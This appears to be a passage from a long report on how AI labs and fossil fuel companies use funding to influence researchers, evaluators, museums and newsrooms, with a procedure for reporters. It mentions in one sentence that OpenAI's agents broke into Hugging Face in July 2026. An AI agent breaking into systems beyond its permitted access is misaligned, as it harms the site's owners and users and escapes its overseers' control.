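sentence score = total ÷ √(total² + 15)

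Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, tested the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" with VADER, which gave it a strongly positive score of 0.735. VADER's dictionary gives "happy" 2.7 points and "natural" 1.5, and the total of 4.2 produces that score.

The word "natural" raises the score of every sentence about natural gas, while "wind" and "solar" have no such effect. The comparison between gas and renewables is therefore unreliable. But this doesn't explain why some centres scored higher on gas than others, because "natural" appears in all of their sentences about it.

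Bordoff and Heal also found that about a third of the 1,556 extracts from Columbia's reports weren't proper sentences. They included tables, page headers and footnotes, and VADER rated almost 80% of them positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT to judge the attitude to gas in all 1,556, the results were much more neutral:

| Attitude to gas in Columbia's extracts | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
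| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

Even in ChatGPT's scoring, positive extracts outnumber negative ones two to one. Bordoff and Heal rescored only Columbia's reports, so we can't tell from this test whether the other centres were less favourable.

Their best argument is that the centres being compared cover different subjects. Columbia's centre writes about pipelines, sanctions and energy markets, while many of the others write mainly about sustainability, so their reports will discuss gas differently whoever funds them. In a shorter critique, *Comments on Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) point out that the centres with less fossil fuel money were more favourable towards oil. This counts against the funding explanation, since most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas.

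An assessor could fairly use the study as a reason to ask these centres for their funding records, but the study is weak evidence that gas money changed what any of them wrote.

### What later reviews found

Hiltner and colleagues searched for all English-language publications on the fossil fuel industry's ties to universities and found only 35, of which 21 were reports by campaign groups, students and the like. The researchers openly criticize the industry and describe universities as a vehicle for obstructing climate action, but they conclude that causal evidence of bias is limited. One of them, Geoffrey Supran, says in Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* that a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily imply bias.

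Universities have been slow to write rules for this money. *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) examined 39 funding policies from 32 leading British and American universities and found that only three mentioned the fossil fuel industry. Oxford's policy, for example, allows the funding if the research has no connection to extraction or would speed up the move to net-zero emissions. The low count doesn't prove that universities neglected the issue, because a general rule on conflicts of interest can cover an oil company without naming it. A few universities have gone further. Princeton announced in 2022 that it would refuse grants from 90 coal and tar sands companies, and Cambridge paused fossil fuel donations in March 2024.

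### Comparing words, actions and investment

An assessor also needs to know whether a company's gifts fit the rest of its business. Mei Li, Gregory Trencher and Jusen Asuka worked out a way to check this in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (2022), which covers the years 2009 to 2020. They collected three kinds of evidence about each company and compared them. The same steps would work for an AI lab:

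| Step | For an oil company | For an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Count terms such as "climate" and "transition" in each annual report | Count terms such as "safety" in annual reports and product announcements |
| Actions | List the company's climate strategies and separate pledges from concrete steps | List the lab's safety commitments and look for proof that it carried out each one |
| Investment | Compare clean energy spending with spending, output and earnings from fossil fuels | Compare the staff and computing used for safety research with the totals for the lab |

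Climate language increased sharply, especially at BP and Shell. All four companies' strategies also improved, but they consisted mostly of pledges. Spending had barely shifted toward low-carbon projects, which by one estimate made up 2.3% of BP's capital spending between 2010 and 2018, 1.3% of Shell's, and about 0.2% of Chevron's and ExxonMobil's. Li and colleagues concluded that the companies were not turning into clean energy businesses and that accusations of greenwashing looked well founded.

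Word counts are the weakest part of the method. A company may write more about climate because investors or regulators demand it, and a real change of strategy could take years to appear in its spending. BP's later record still supports the conclusion. In 2020 the company promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in 2023, then abandoned it in February 2025 and cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year.

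The investment step will be the most revealing one for AI labs and the hardest to complete, because the labs rarely publish how they divide their computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI did give a figure that outsiders could test, when it promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The following year Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received it.

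### BP and three London museums

BP's museum sponsorship raises a different problem, since a gallery doesn't produce findings about oil.

| Museum | What BP paid for | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Tate | General sponsorship, worth £3.8 million from 1990 to 2006 | Ended in 2017 |
| National Portrait Gallery | The annual BP Portrait Award, for about 30 years | Ended in December 2022 |
| British Museum | Exhibitions since 1996, then £50 million towards refurbishment | Ten-year deal announced in December 2023 |

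Tate disclosed how much BP had paid it only after campaigners took the gallery to an information tribunal. The payments averaged about £224,000 a year, which is very little for a company of BP's size to pay to have its name on the walls of a national gallery. When the sponsorship ended, BP blamed a difficult business environment, not the protesters who had staged performances in Tate's galleries for years.

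BP had a representative on the panel that judged the portrait award it sponsored at the National Portrait Gallery, though nobody has shown that this judge favoured any particular kind of portrait. In 2019 another judge, the painter Gary Hume, joined dozens of artists in asking the gallery to drop BP. The gallery took BP off the panel for the 2020 prize, and a law firm has since taken over the sponsorship.

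The British Museum's deal with BP is worth £5 million a year. BP's previous package gave four arts institutions a combined £7.5 million over five years, or an average of £375,000 each per year. In 2016, before this deal, the campaign coalition Art Not Oil argued that a Day of the Dead event at the museum had helped BP court the Mexican government while the company was seeking drilling licences. The museum denied that sponsors influence its content.

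The museums have given serious reasons for taking the money. The British Museum doesn't charge for general entry, its roofs leak, and its refurbishment could cost around £1 billion. Its director, Nicholas Cullinan, ran the National Portrait Gallery when BP's sponsorship ended there, but he has defended the new deal, arguing that a museum needs very good reasons to refuse money that helps keep it free. English charity law supports this view, because the regulator tells trustees to start by assuming they will accept a donation. Tate's ethics committee decided in 2010 that taking a moral position on the oil industry was outside the gallery's charitable purposes.

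These arguments explain why a museum accepts the money, but not how much credit BP deserves for giving it. Visitors benefit from a mended roof whoever pays for it. BP also gets to appear beside an institution the public trusts, which companies know is valuable. Hiltner and colleagues quote a 2017 memo in which a public relations firm suggested Princeton University to BP as a partner that could help in "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon".

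### When the money bent the work

The clearest examples of distorted research involve a company that needed a particular answer soon. TransAlta, a Canadian coal company, funded a University of Alberta professor who reported that coal plants did not harm the health of people living nearby. Emails released under freedom of information law showed that the company had helped assign, review and publicise the research, and that the professor had asked for its comments on drafts. TransAlta then used the work, which had not been peer-reviewed, to lobby against closing coal plants.

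While Exxon, ExxonMobil's predecessor, was appealing against $5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, it also paid academics to write about the faults of such awards. A 2008 study by the legal scholar Shireen Barday found that corporate-funded articles argued against punitive damages, while articles with university or government funding overwhelmingly defended them. In court, Exxon's lawyers cited articles the company had funded without mentioning the funding. The US Supreme Court noticed, and in its 2008 ruling on the spill it declined to rely on research Exxon had helped to fund, though it cut the damages to about $500 million for other reasons.

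By contrast, ExxonMobil had no court case or vote that depended on the result of the Stanford wind study, NASA paid for part of the work, and a scientific journal reviewed it. The sponsors controlled the project's budget, so their votes alone don't predict whether research will be distorted. It seems to matter more whether the company has an immediate use for the result and whether it sees the work before independent reviewers do. Some universities still let companies see work early. According to DeSmog's *How Oil And Gas Companies Infiltrate Higher Education to Maintain Influence* (2024), Louisiana State University let oil companies that had given it money review academic studies.

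This pattern rests on a few unrepresentative cases. The TransAlta emails came out because the University of Alberta is public and has to answer records requests. Stanford is private and doesn't, so the lack of similar emails from there is weak evidence that none exist. An assessor of an AI lab could start with any research the lab has cited in a lawsuit or to a legislature, and ask the researchers whether the lab saw a draft.

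## When a lab funds the people who judge it

Professors, safety evaluators and journalists supply much of what the public knows about AI labs, and many of them take the labs' money. That gives them a conflict of interest, because they owe the public an honest judgement but stand to gain or lose by what they conclude. The conflict exists even if it never influences their conclusions. A professor with a grant from Google may be scrupulous, but a reader can't tell that from the professor's papers.

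### How money influences people who mean well

A donor can shape research by suggesting topics. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to people doing safety research on open-weight models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) listed promising directions and invited other ideas. The topics are sensible, but the credits favour questions that a researcher can answer with Tinker over questions such as whether the company should have released its own open-weight models.

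Recipients also worry about losing the next grant. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, as Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) recount in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. Other faculties could infer, without any warning from the company, that they might lose funding for similar actions.

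Access to unreleased models can matter more to an evaluator than money, and one that publishes a harsh report risks losing that access. A list of grants would not show this dependence.

Job prospects also tie researchers to labs. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A student who hopes to join a lab has a reason to soften criticism of it even before receiving any money from it.

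### Professors and large technology companies

Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School counted how many computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever received a grant or award from a large technology company. They checked the professors' websites and CVs against a list of 14 companies that included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

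| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases | Funded, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| Published on AI ethics, 2015 to 2020 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

Of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories, 32 had some financial link to these companies, counting past jobs, internships and PhD funding.

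The headline percentages leave out everyone whose funding the Abdallas couldn't establish, so the true figure for all computer science professors could be from 29% to 73%. A small award from ten years ago also counts the same as a large current grant. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company funding than other AI professors, so the figures are no evidence that companies singled out the ethicists. The Abdallas warn that the industry's general interest in AI could explain much of the pattern.

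The Abdallas' comparison with tobacco covers four things a company can gain by funding universities: a better public image, influence over the university's decisions, influence over research questions, and a supply of sympathetic academics. They argue that funding distorts research whatever the donor intends, and they don't accuse technology companies of planning any of this. They point out that Google also treated funding as a source of bias when it dismissed critical research because its rival Oracle had helped pay for it. When early readers replied that peer review would catch any bias, the Abdallas answered that peer review in medicine hadn't solved the tobacco problem.

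That is a good answer, but the comparison has a serious gap. Barnes and Bero showed that reviewers with tobacco ties reached different conclusions about passive smoking than reviewers without them. The Abdallas counted the professors who had received money but did not test whether their papers were more favorable to the companies. They chose tobacco partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", which helps persuade readers but isn't evidence. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

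Companies sometimes pay for criticism of themselves, but that support doesn't always last. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell worked at Google when they helped write a well-known critique of large language models. Both left within months, Gebru after a dispute over the paper.

Newer studies measure industry funding paper by paper. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that the industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. This is compatible with the Abdallas' much higher figures, which count a professor as funded for life after one award, even though that award needn't pay for any particular paper. Mohamed Abdalla and other colleagues (2023) found that industry authors' presence in language research grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. Both datasets stop in 2022, so they miss most of the money that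 arrived after ChatGPT.

### Safety groups and the price of AI shares

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that groups like this "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

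The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient as by far the biggest funder in AI safety. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so until now the field has depended mainly on an older technology fortune. But Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors provided over $200 million of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Berger expects many new donors to be Anthropic staff.

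Nobody has published the percentage of future safety funding that depends on AI shares. Nan Ransohoff has projected new giving that Berger rounds to about $40 billion a year. That projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and it covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare. Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the labs is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That goes further than the evidence, because donors haven't said how much they will give to safety, but scrutiny does seem to be growing more dependent on those valuations.

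The sums move quickly. When Anthropic's stock rose in its first two weeks or so, the co-founders' $112 billion pledge gained roughly $50 billion, or 25 times what Coefficient expects to give away in the whole of 2026. It could fall just as fast. A safety group can estimate its own exposure:

fall in budget = share of budget from AI wealth × fall in AI share prices

A hypothetical group that gets 60% of its money from AI wealth would lose 30% of its budget if AI shares halved and its donors cut their giving in proportion. The group would therefore have a financial interest in the success of the companies it examines. That interest probably matters less for a single evaluation than for large questions, such as whether governments should halt AI development, because one critical report is unlikely to move the share price of a company worth over a trillion dollars.

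Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that its Anthropic donors are just individuals. Having many donors helps because none of them can punish a grantee alone, but they all hold the same stock. Coefficient also has personal ties to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Anthropic's president. The OpenAI Foundation is the obvious alternative, but OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads its work on AI resilience.

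When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, safety groups lost a major donor. FTX's charitable fund broke promises to grantees, and some had to worry about returning money they had already spent. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that a crash in Anthropic's shares would not lead to similar demands for repayment, because staff earned their shares legitimately. A crash could still leave grantees without next year's money. Donors can reduce that risk by selling shares early and holding the proceeds in cash or a broad mix of investments.

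### What labs disclose about their evaluators

Labs also pay or invite outsiders to test models before release. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute asked nine companies who had tested their latest models, and whether each tester had financial ties, governance ties or a "material commercial dependency" on the company. OpenAI gave the most useful answer:

| OpenAI's testers | Listed as free of financial ties | Listed as free of governance ties | Listed as free of commercial dependency |
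|---|---|---|---|
| The US and UK government institutes, and the nonprofit METR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI also gives all its testers free credits as needed. It doesn't regard these as a financial incentive, since the testers mainly use them for the evaluations. Google DeepMind said it pays testers for their time and that the payment never depends on what they find. That rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but a firm that depends on testing contracts still wants the next one. Anthropic and Meta returned the survey but appear to have left this question blank. Four companies, including xAI, didn't return it.

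Paying testers is not wrong in itself, because without payment only governments and charities could do the work, and the charities increasingly rely on AI wealth. The right to approve publication may matter more than the fee. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own safety report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of testers' findings, so readers have to trust the company to include bad news.

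### OpenAI's money for newsrooms

*How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms in the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Richard Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Some of OpenAI's money went through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, and he discloses that both are occasional consulting clients of his.

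Tofel thinks newsrooms should not vet donors for their politics or business practices. A newsroom that banned some donors would invite doubts about whether it could cover them fairly, and it would seem to endorse every donor it accepted. Refusing corporate money wouldn't solve the problem, because nearly all large gifts come from business success. This is a strong argument against a moral test, but a newsroom could still decline money from any company its reporters are currently investigating, without judging the company's character.

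He sees the grants as marketing that may also soften demands for regulation, and notes that they matter far more to newsrooms than to OpenAI. He advises newsrooms that accept them to expect the money to stop, as it did when Facebook lost interest in news. They should also name OpenAI as the source, even when an intermediary passed on the grant, and spend a comparable amount on reporting about AI companies. He reminds them that publishers are fighting OpenAI in court over its use of their articles.

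OpenAI's latest gift to Lenfest is worth $10 million, half of it in product credits (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). OpenAI is this round's only funder. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) writes favourably about the programme from the inside. He hired two of its fellows while he was a technology director at ProPublica, and he never felt that he had to abandon the newsroom's very careful approach to AI. But a rich and respected newsroom is well placed to resist pressure, and a small local paper might have a different experience.

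The OpenAI Foundation gives newsrooms more freedom. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million from the second People-First AI Fund, an average of about $307,000 each. Community journalism is one of three priorities, but the announcement gives no total for it. Recipients include Honolulu Civil Beat, which uses AI to make the state legislature's records easier to search, and the American Journalism Project, which supports other newsrooms. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI tools or none, which removes most of the worry about promoting ChatGPT. A newsroom that wants another grant may still hesitate to investigate the donor, although only a few of this year's recipients had received one before.

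OpenAI's largest payments to publishers are for licensing, not grants. News Corp's 2024 licensing deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, ten times Tofel's total for newsroom grants. Axios took OpenAI money to expand its local coverage and has still reported on the labs' retreat from their safety pledges. That is only one example, but assessors should look for evidence of this kind.

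AI companies' critics fund journalism too. A nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend $10 million on coverage of AI (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Reporters who take that money should disclose it the same way they would disclose money from a lab.

### The subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, the company's lawyers subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News. One was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had spoken to about the restructuring.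 He also said insurers later refused to cover the group.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so OpenAI wanted to know who funded it and whether it was coordinating with him. Both groups said that Musk did not fund them. OpenAI has good reason to look for hidden backers because Musk is suing it, and subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. But it doesn't need a list of every journalist a group has spoken to in order to find out whether Musk funds that group. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the situation "doesn't seem great".

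OpenAI's first People-First AI Fund was taking applications from nonprofits that same autumn. There's no evidence that OpenAI planned the two together, but a small charity deciding whether to criticise the company could reasonably consider whether it might lose a grant or need lawyers.

Kwon's question about funding also applies to people who grade OpenAI. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of the seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. There is no sign that the reviewers favoured Musk, since they gave his company an F. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how much any one reviewer affected OpenAI's result.

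### Safeguards and the Alignment Project

Donors and recipients can protect independence in several ways, and each leaves some of the problem in place.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers mistaking funded work for independent work | Any bias in the work itself |
| Unrestricted grants | The donor directing how the recipient spends the money | The donor's choice of recipient, and the hope of another grant |
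| Long fixed terms | Threats to cut payments midway | Caution as the term runs out |
| A selection panel the donor does not appoint | The donor picking friendly researchers | The donor's choice of field, and its freedom to stop giving |
| Pooled funds | Dependence on a single company | Interests that the contributors share |

Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies and probably the weakest. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the guess was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. The Abdallas would rather cut most financial ties between companies and researchers than disclose them. That would work well for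 ethics professors, but safety researchers would lose access to models unless labs were legally required to provide it, which the Abdallas also want.

Pooling works best when donors have different interests. The safety group FAR.AI, which has tested safeguards for OpenAI, raised over $30 million in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its main backers included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by the labs' industry body. FAR.AI could lose any one of them and carry on. A pool funded only by AI companies would be much less reassuring on a subject such as regulation.

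OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project is pooled with other funders' money, and the recipients are selected independently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the project in July 2025 to pay for outside research on alignment. The grant, worth about £5.6 million, makes up about a fifth of a £27 million fund that also includes money from governments, charities, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed those in depth, and 60 won funding.

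In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said that its money would help the project fund more proposals that had already passed review and would not influence the selection process. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, OpenAI's share would cover about 12 of them. The proposals existed before OpenAI announced its grant, so the company had little chance to steer their topics. This arrangement is much better than a fellowship in which the lab's own staff propose the projects.

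The advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board. He was already an adviser when the project began, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported, so the grant isn't why he has the seat. But the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the advisory board as leading the project, so the UK AI Security Institute should explain whether he has any say over awards. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the funders may also consider paying for projects above the usual £1 million limit, and a lab that did so might be choosing projects itself.

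The institute that runs the project also tests OpenAI's models before release. OpenAI had already announced the grant when it listed the institute in the survey as having no financial ties to the company. OpenAI can defend that answer, because the money is for outside researchers and Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer it. But OpenAI provides a fifth of the project's funding, and readers of the survey should have been told about it.

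The 60 projects include work on economic theory and the mathematics of training, which may prove valuable but is unlikely to embarrass OpenAI soon. The grant is good evidence that OpenAI will pay for alignment research it doesn't control, but not that it will pay for an independent investigation of its own releases.

### A procedure for reporters

A reporter covering a lab's gift can do most of the necessary checking in a few calls:

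1. Ask the recipient how much money has arrived, how much of the gift is credits, and what share of its annual budget the gift covers.
2. Ask who chose the recipient and the topic, whether the lab can see or approve work before publication, and when the lab can stop paying.
3. Ask about other ties, including model access, board seats, job offers and other donors who hold the lab's shares.
4. Look for criticism of the lab that the recipient has published since it took the money. If there is none, ask why, but don't assume that the money is the reason.
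5. Tell readers about your own outlet's grants, credits and licensing deals with the lab, and any lawsuit against it. Name the lab even if the money came through an intermediary, and give the amount if you know it.
6. Put the main findings to both the lab and the recipient before publication.

A story about a lab's gift should mention the lab's other conduct if that conduct concerns the same people or the same problem as the gift, or if the lab has used the gift to answer criticism. A story about the People-First AI Fund should mention the subpoenas, because the fund and the subpoenas both affect how freely nonprofits can criticise OpenAI. A story about OpenAI's grants to newsrooms should mention the copyright cases. Neither the subpoenas nor the copyright cases are relevant to a story about the OpenAI Foundation paying a university to collect data on tumours, unless the university is a party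 to one of the disputes.

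## How giving affects a company's later conduct and how it is judged

A company's gifts may also be linked to its later behaviour and to how leniently officials treat it. Commentators often treat four separate claims as one: that companies give more after doing harm, that they behave worse after giving, that generous companies are punished less, and that giving leads to political help. Nearly all the evidence comes from American companies outside AI, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

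### Giving after harm

Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, tested whether companies do good to make up for harm. They used ratings of nearly 3,000 listed American companies from 1991 to 2005. The rating firm, KLD, checked each company every year against about 80 yes-or-no items. Some items were strengths, such as charitable giving or volunteer programmes, and others were concerns, such as tax disputes. Kotchen and Moon added up the strengths and the concerns separately and estimated:

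strengths this year = β × concerns last year + effects of profit, debt, size, year and company

The equation includes an effect for each company, so it compares each company with itself in other years, and permanent differences between companies, such as a drug maker and a bank, can't produce the result. β was 0.10, so if a company's concerns rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), its strengths would be expected to rise by a tenth of a standard deviation the next year. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would move an average company from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The effect is small, but it was clearly positive in nine of 14 industries and clearly negative in none.

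After concerns about the environment or human rights, the companies tended to do good in the same area, but after concerns about how they were governed, they mostly did good elsewhere. An assessor should check whether a gift addresses the problem people complained about. If a lab closes a safety team, funding outside safety research at least responds to the criticism, whereas funding a literacy course would not.

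The ratings are the study's main weakness. Kotchen and Moon cite earlier research that compared KLD's environmental ratings with pollution records and found that the concerns summarized past performance well but the strengths had no predictive value. Raters may also look more closely at companies in the news, and so record more strengths and more concerns for them. The 2011 draft called the relationship causal, but the abstract of the 2012 published version omits the word.

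Hurricane Katrina provided a cleaner test for gifts of money because companies could not have planned for it. Muller and Kräussl (2011) found that after the hurricane, companies with poor social reputations lost more on the stock market and were more likely to donate.

Kang, Germann and Grewal (2016), in *Washing Away Your Sins?*, tested whether doing good to make amends for harm pays off financially. They followed more than 4,500 companies for up to 19 years, using linked equations in which good works, harm and financial performance could each affect the others. Good works generally paid off, but companies that did them to make amends did not seem able to "wash away their sins", as Germann put it in Gilroy (2016), *Corporate social responsibility*. The finding depends partly on the researchers' assumptions about which of the three changes first. It also concerns financial performance, and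 a gift that doesn't improve that might still improve a legislator's opinion of the company.

### Worse behaviour after giving

Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), people who had just had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job.

*License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) looked for the same tendency in companies. Its sample was the 49 companies in the 2002 Fortune 500 whose chief executives had received enough press coverage to study. Companies that had done more good went on to do more harm, at a rate of roughly one harmful action for every five good ones, according to Nealon, who reported the study for the University of California, Riverside. The link was stronger when the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

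The sample of forty-nine companies is small, and it is unrepresentative because they were chosen by press coverage. Big, famous companies do more good and bad things, and raters notice more of what they do. The five-to-one ratio is an average across these companies and doesn't show that the good actions caused the bad ones.

*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, by Perkins, Liu and colleagues, used a much larger sample of about 7,400 yearly observations. It compared each company's social score with a target based on the company's own past and its peers. When the target was based on peers alone, each point above it was associated with a fall of 0.12 in the company's good-works score the next year and a rise of 0.42 in its harm score. Companies below the target improved on both.

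Chance could produce much the same pattern. A company that usually scores 60 might get 70 in a lucky year and drop back to 60 the next, which would look as though success had made it careless. The supplementary document repeats the analysis with other targets and another ratings provider, but neither change removes this problem. Chance less easily explains why the swings were mostly smaller at companies with more short-term investors, where executives probably have less freedom to spend on good works.

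Psychologists have run many more experiments on individuals. They usually report the result as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation

The last column below converts d into the probability that a randomly chosen person who has just done something good behaves worse than a randomly chosen person who hasn't. A value of 50% means no effect.

| Estimate | d | Chance of behaving worse |
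|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues (2015), 91 studies | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott (2019), first correction | 0.18 | 55% |
| Kuper and Bott (2019), second correction | −0.05 | 49% |

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg noticed that published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones. This suggests publication bias, in which studies with striking results are more likely to be published than those that find nothing. Kuper and Bott applied two standard corrections for it and got estimates ranging from a small effect to none. The corrections can be unreliable when studies differ as much as these do, so it isn't clear which estimate is closer to the truth. A later meta-analysis led by Amanda Rotella found a larger effect when other people were watching. If that finding holds, moral licensing may matter more for companies than the averages suggest, because most corporate giving is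 public.

Even if the effect is reliable in individuals, it might not carry over to a large company, where the person who approves a grant seldom sets a release date. At a lab still run by its founders, the same person could do both.

Famous scandals add little to this evidence. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* cites Volkswagen, which publicised its efforts to make its cars greener before its emissions scandal, and Enron, whose chief executive Kenneth Lay was a leading philanthropist. People remember these cases because they ended badly, and nobody keeps a comparable list of generous companies that never had a scandal.

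On this evidence an assessor has no good reason to expect worse conduct from a lab because it gives.

### Sound management as a shared cause

Giving and good conduct may instead have a common cause. Careful managers might test products properly, keep honest accounts and also run a decent charity programme. In support of this, Kim, Park and Wier (2012) found that American companies with better social ratings were less likely to manipulate their reported earnings, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission was less likely to investigate their executives. In *Bolstering Managers’ Resistance to Temptation*, Beaudoin, Cianci and colleagues (2018) similarly link individual managers' resistance to temptation to their company's commitment to social responsibility.

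This is compatible with the finding that companies give more after harm, since a well-run company could do less harm than its rivals and still give more after a bad year. But when Kotchen and Moon compared companies with each other, those with more concerns also had more strengths, which is the opposite of what we would expect if well-run companies gave more and did less harm. The type of harm may explain the difference, since a manager who would never falsify accounts might still run a polluting factory.

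Counting investigations also has a weakness as a measure of honesty. If officials think well of generous companies, they may investigate them less.

### Leniency from prosecutors

The halo effect is the tendency to judge one part of a company's conduct more kindly because another part is admirable. It is hard to detect among customers because they may have other reasons to favour a generous company. They might take its charity as a sign of well-made products, or enjoy giving to a good cause through their purchases. Neither reason applies to prosecutors, so Hong and Liskovich (2015) studied them instead in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*.

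One study compared companies' social ratings with their penalties under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. Better-rated companies paid less, even after the researchers accounted for the seriousness of the offence. They estimated that either giving about 20% more to charity or fixing a serious labour problem, such as child labour, was associated with fines about 40% lower.

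That discount is suspiciously large for so small a change. American authorities settle at most a few dozen of these cases a year, so a few unusual ones could affect the estimate. Companies with good ratings may also have better lawyers, or may cooperate in ways the data don't capture. Authorities can properly reduce penalties for cooperation, which is different from reducing them for charity.

The study still gives a regulator reason to take an easy precaution. The staff who propose a penalty for an AI lab could work from a file that omits the lab's philanthropy, unless the law makes it relevant.

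### Charity as political influence

The evidence that companies use charity politically is the strongest of the four. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi, 2020) studied the charitable foundations of large American companies. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, its foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell for a while. The companies' political action committees, which donate openly to campaigns, followed the same pattern.

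The economists estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times the amount the companies' political action committees gave. By the same estimate, about 94% of the giving had other motives, so the study is a poor reason to dismiss corporate charity in general.

*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the same economists and Hackinen, examined comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

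As with the tobacco industry's reviewers, the companies may have picked groups that already agreed with them, perhaps when a rule they cared about was coming up. Even then, the agency might mistake a company and several charities for independent voices. Taking the money can also hurt the charity. In 2011 the president of GLAAD, an LGBT advocacy group, resigned after critics pointed out that the group had backed AT&T's planned takeover of T-Mobile and had taken $50,000 from AT&T.

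An agency writing rules for AI could ask every nonprofit that comments on them whether it has received money, credits or model access from a lab in the past few years. It shouldn't throw out comments from those that say yes, because many will know the subject well.

### The money for mathematicians

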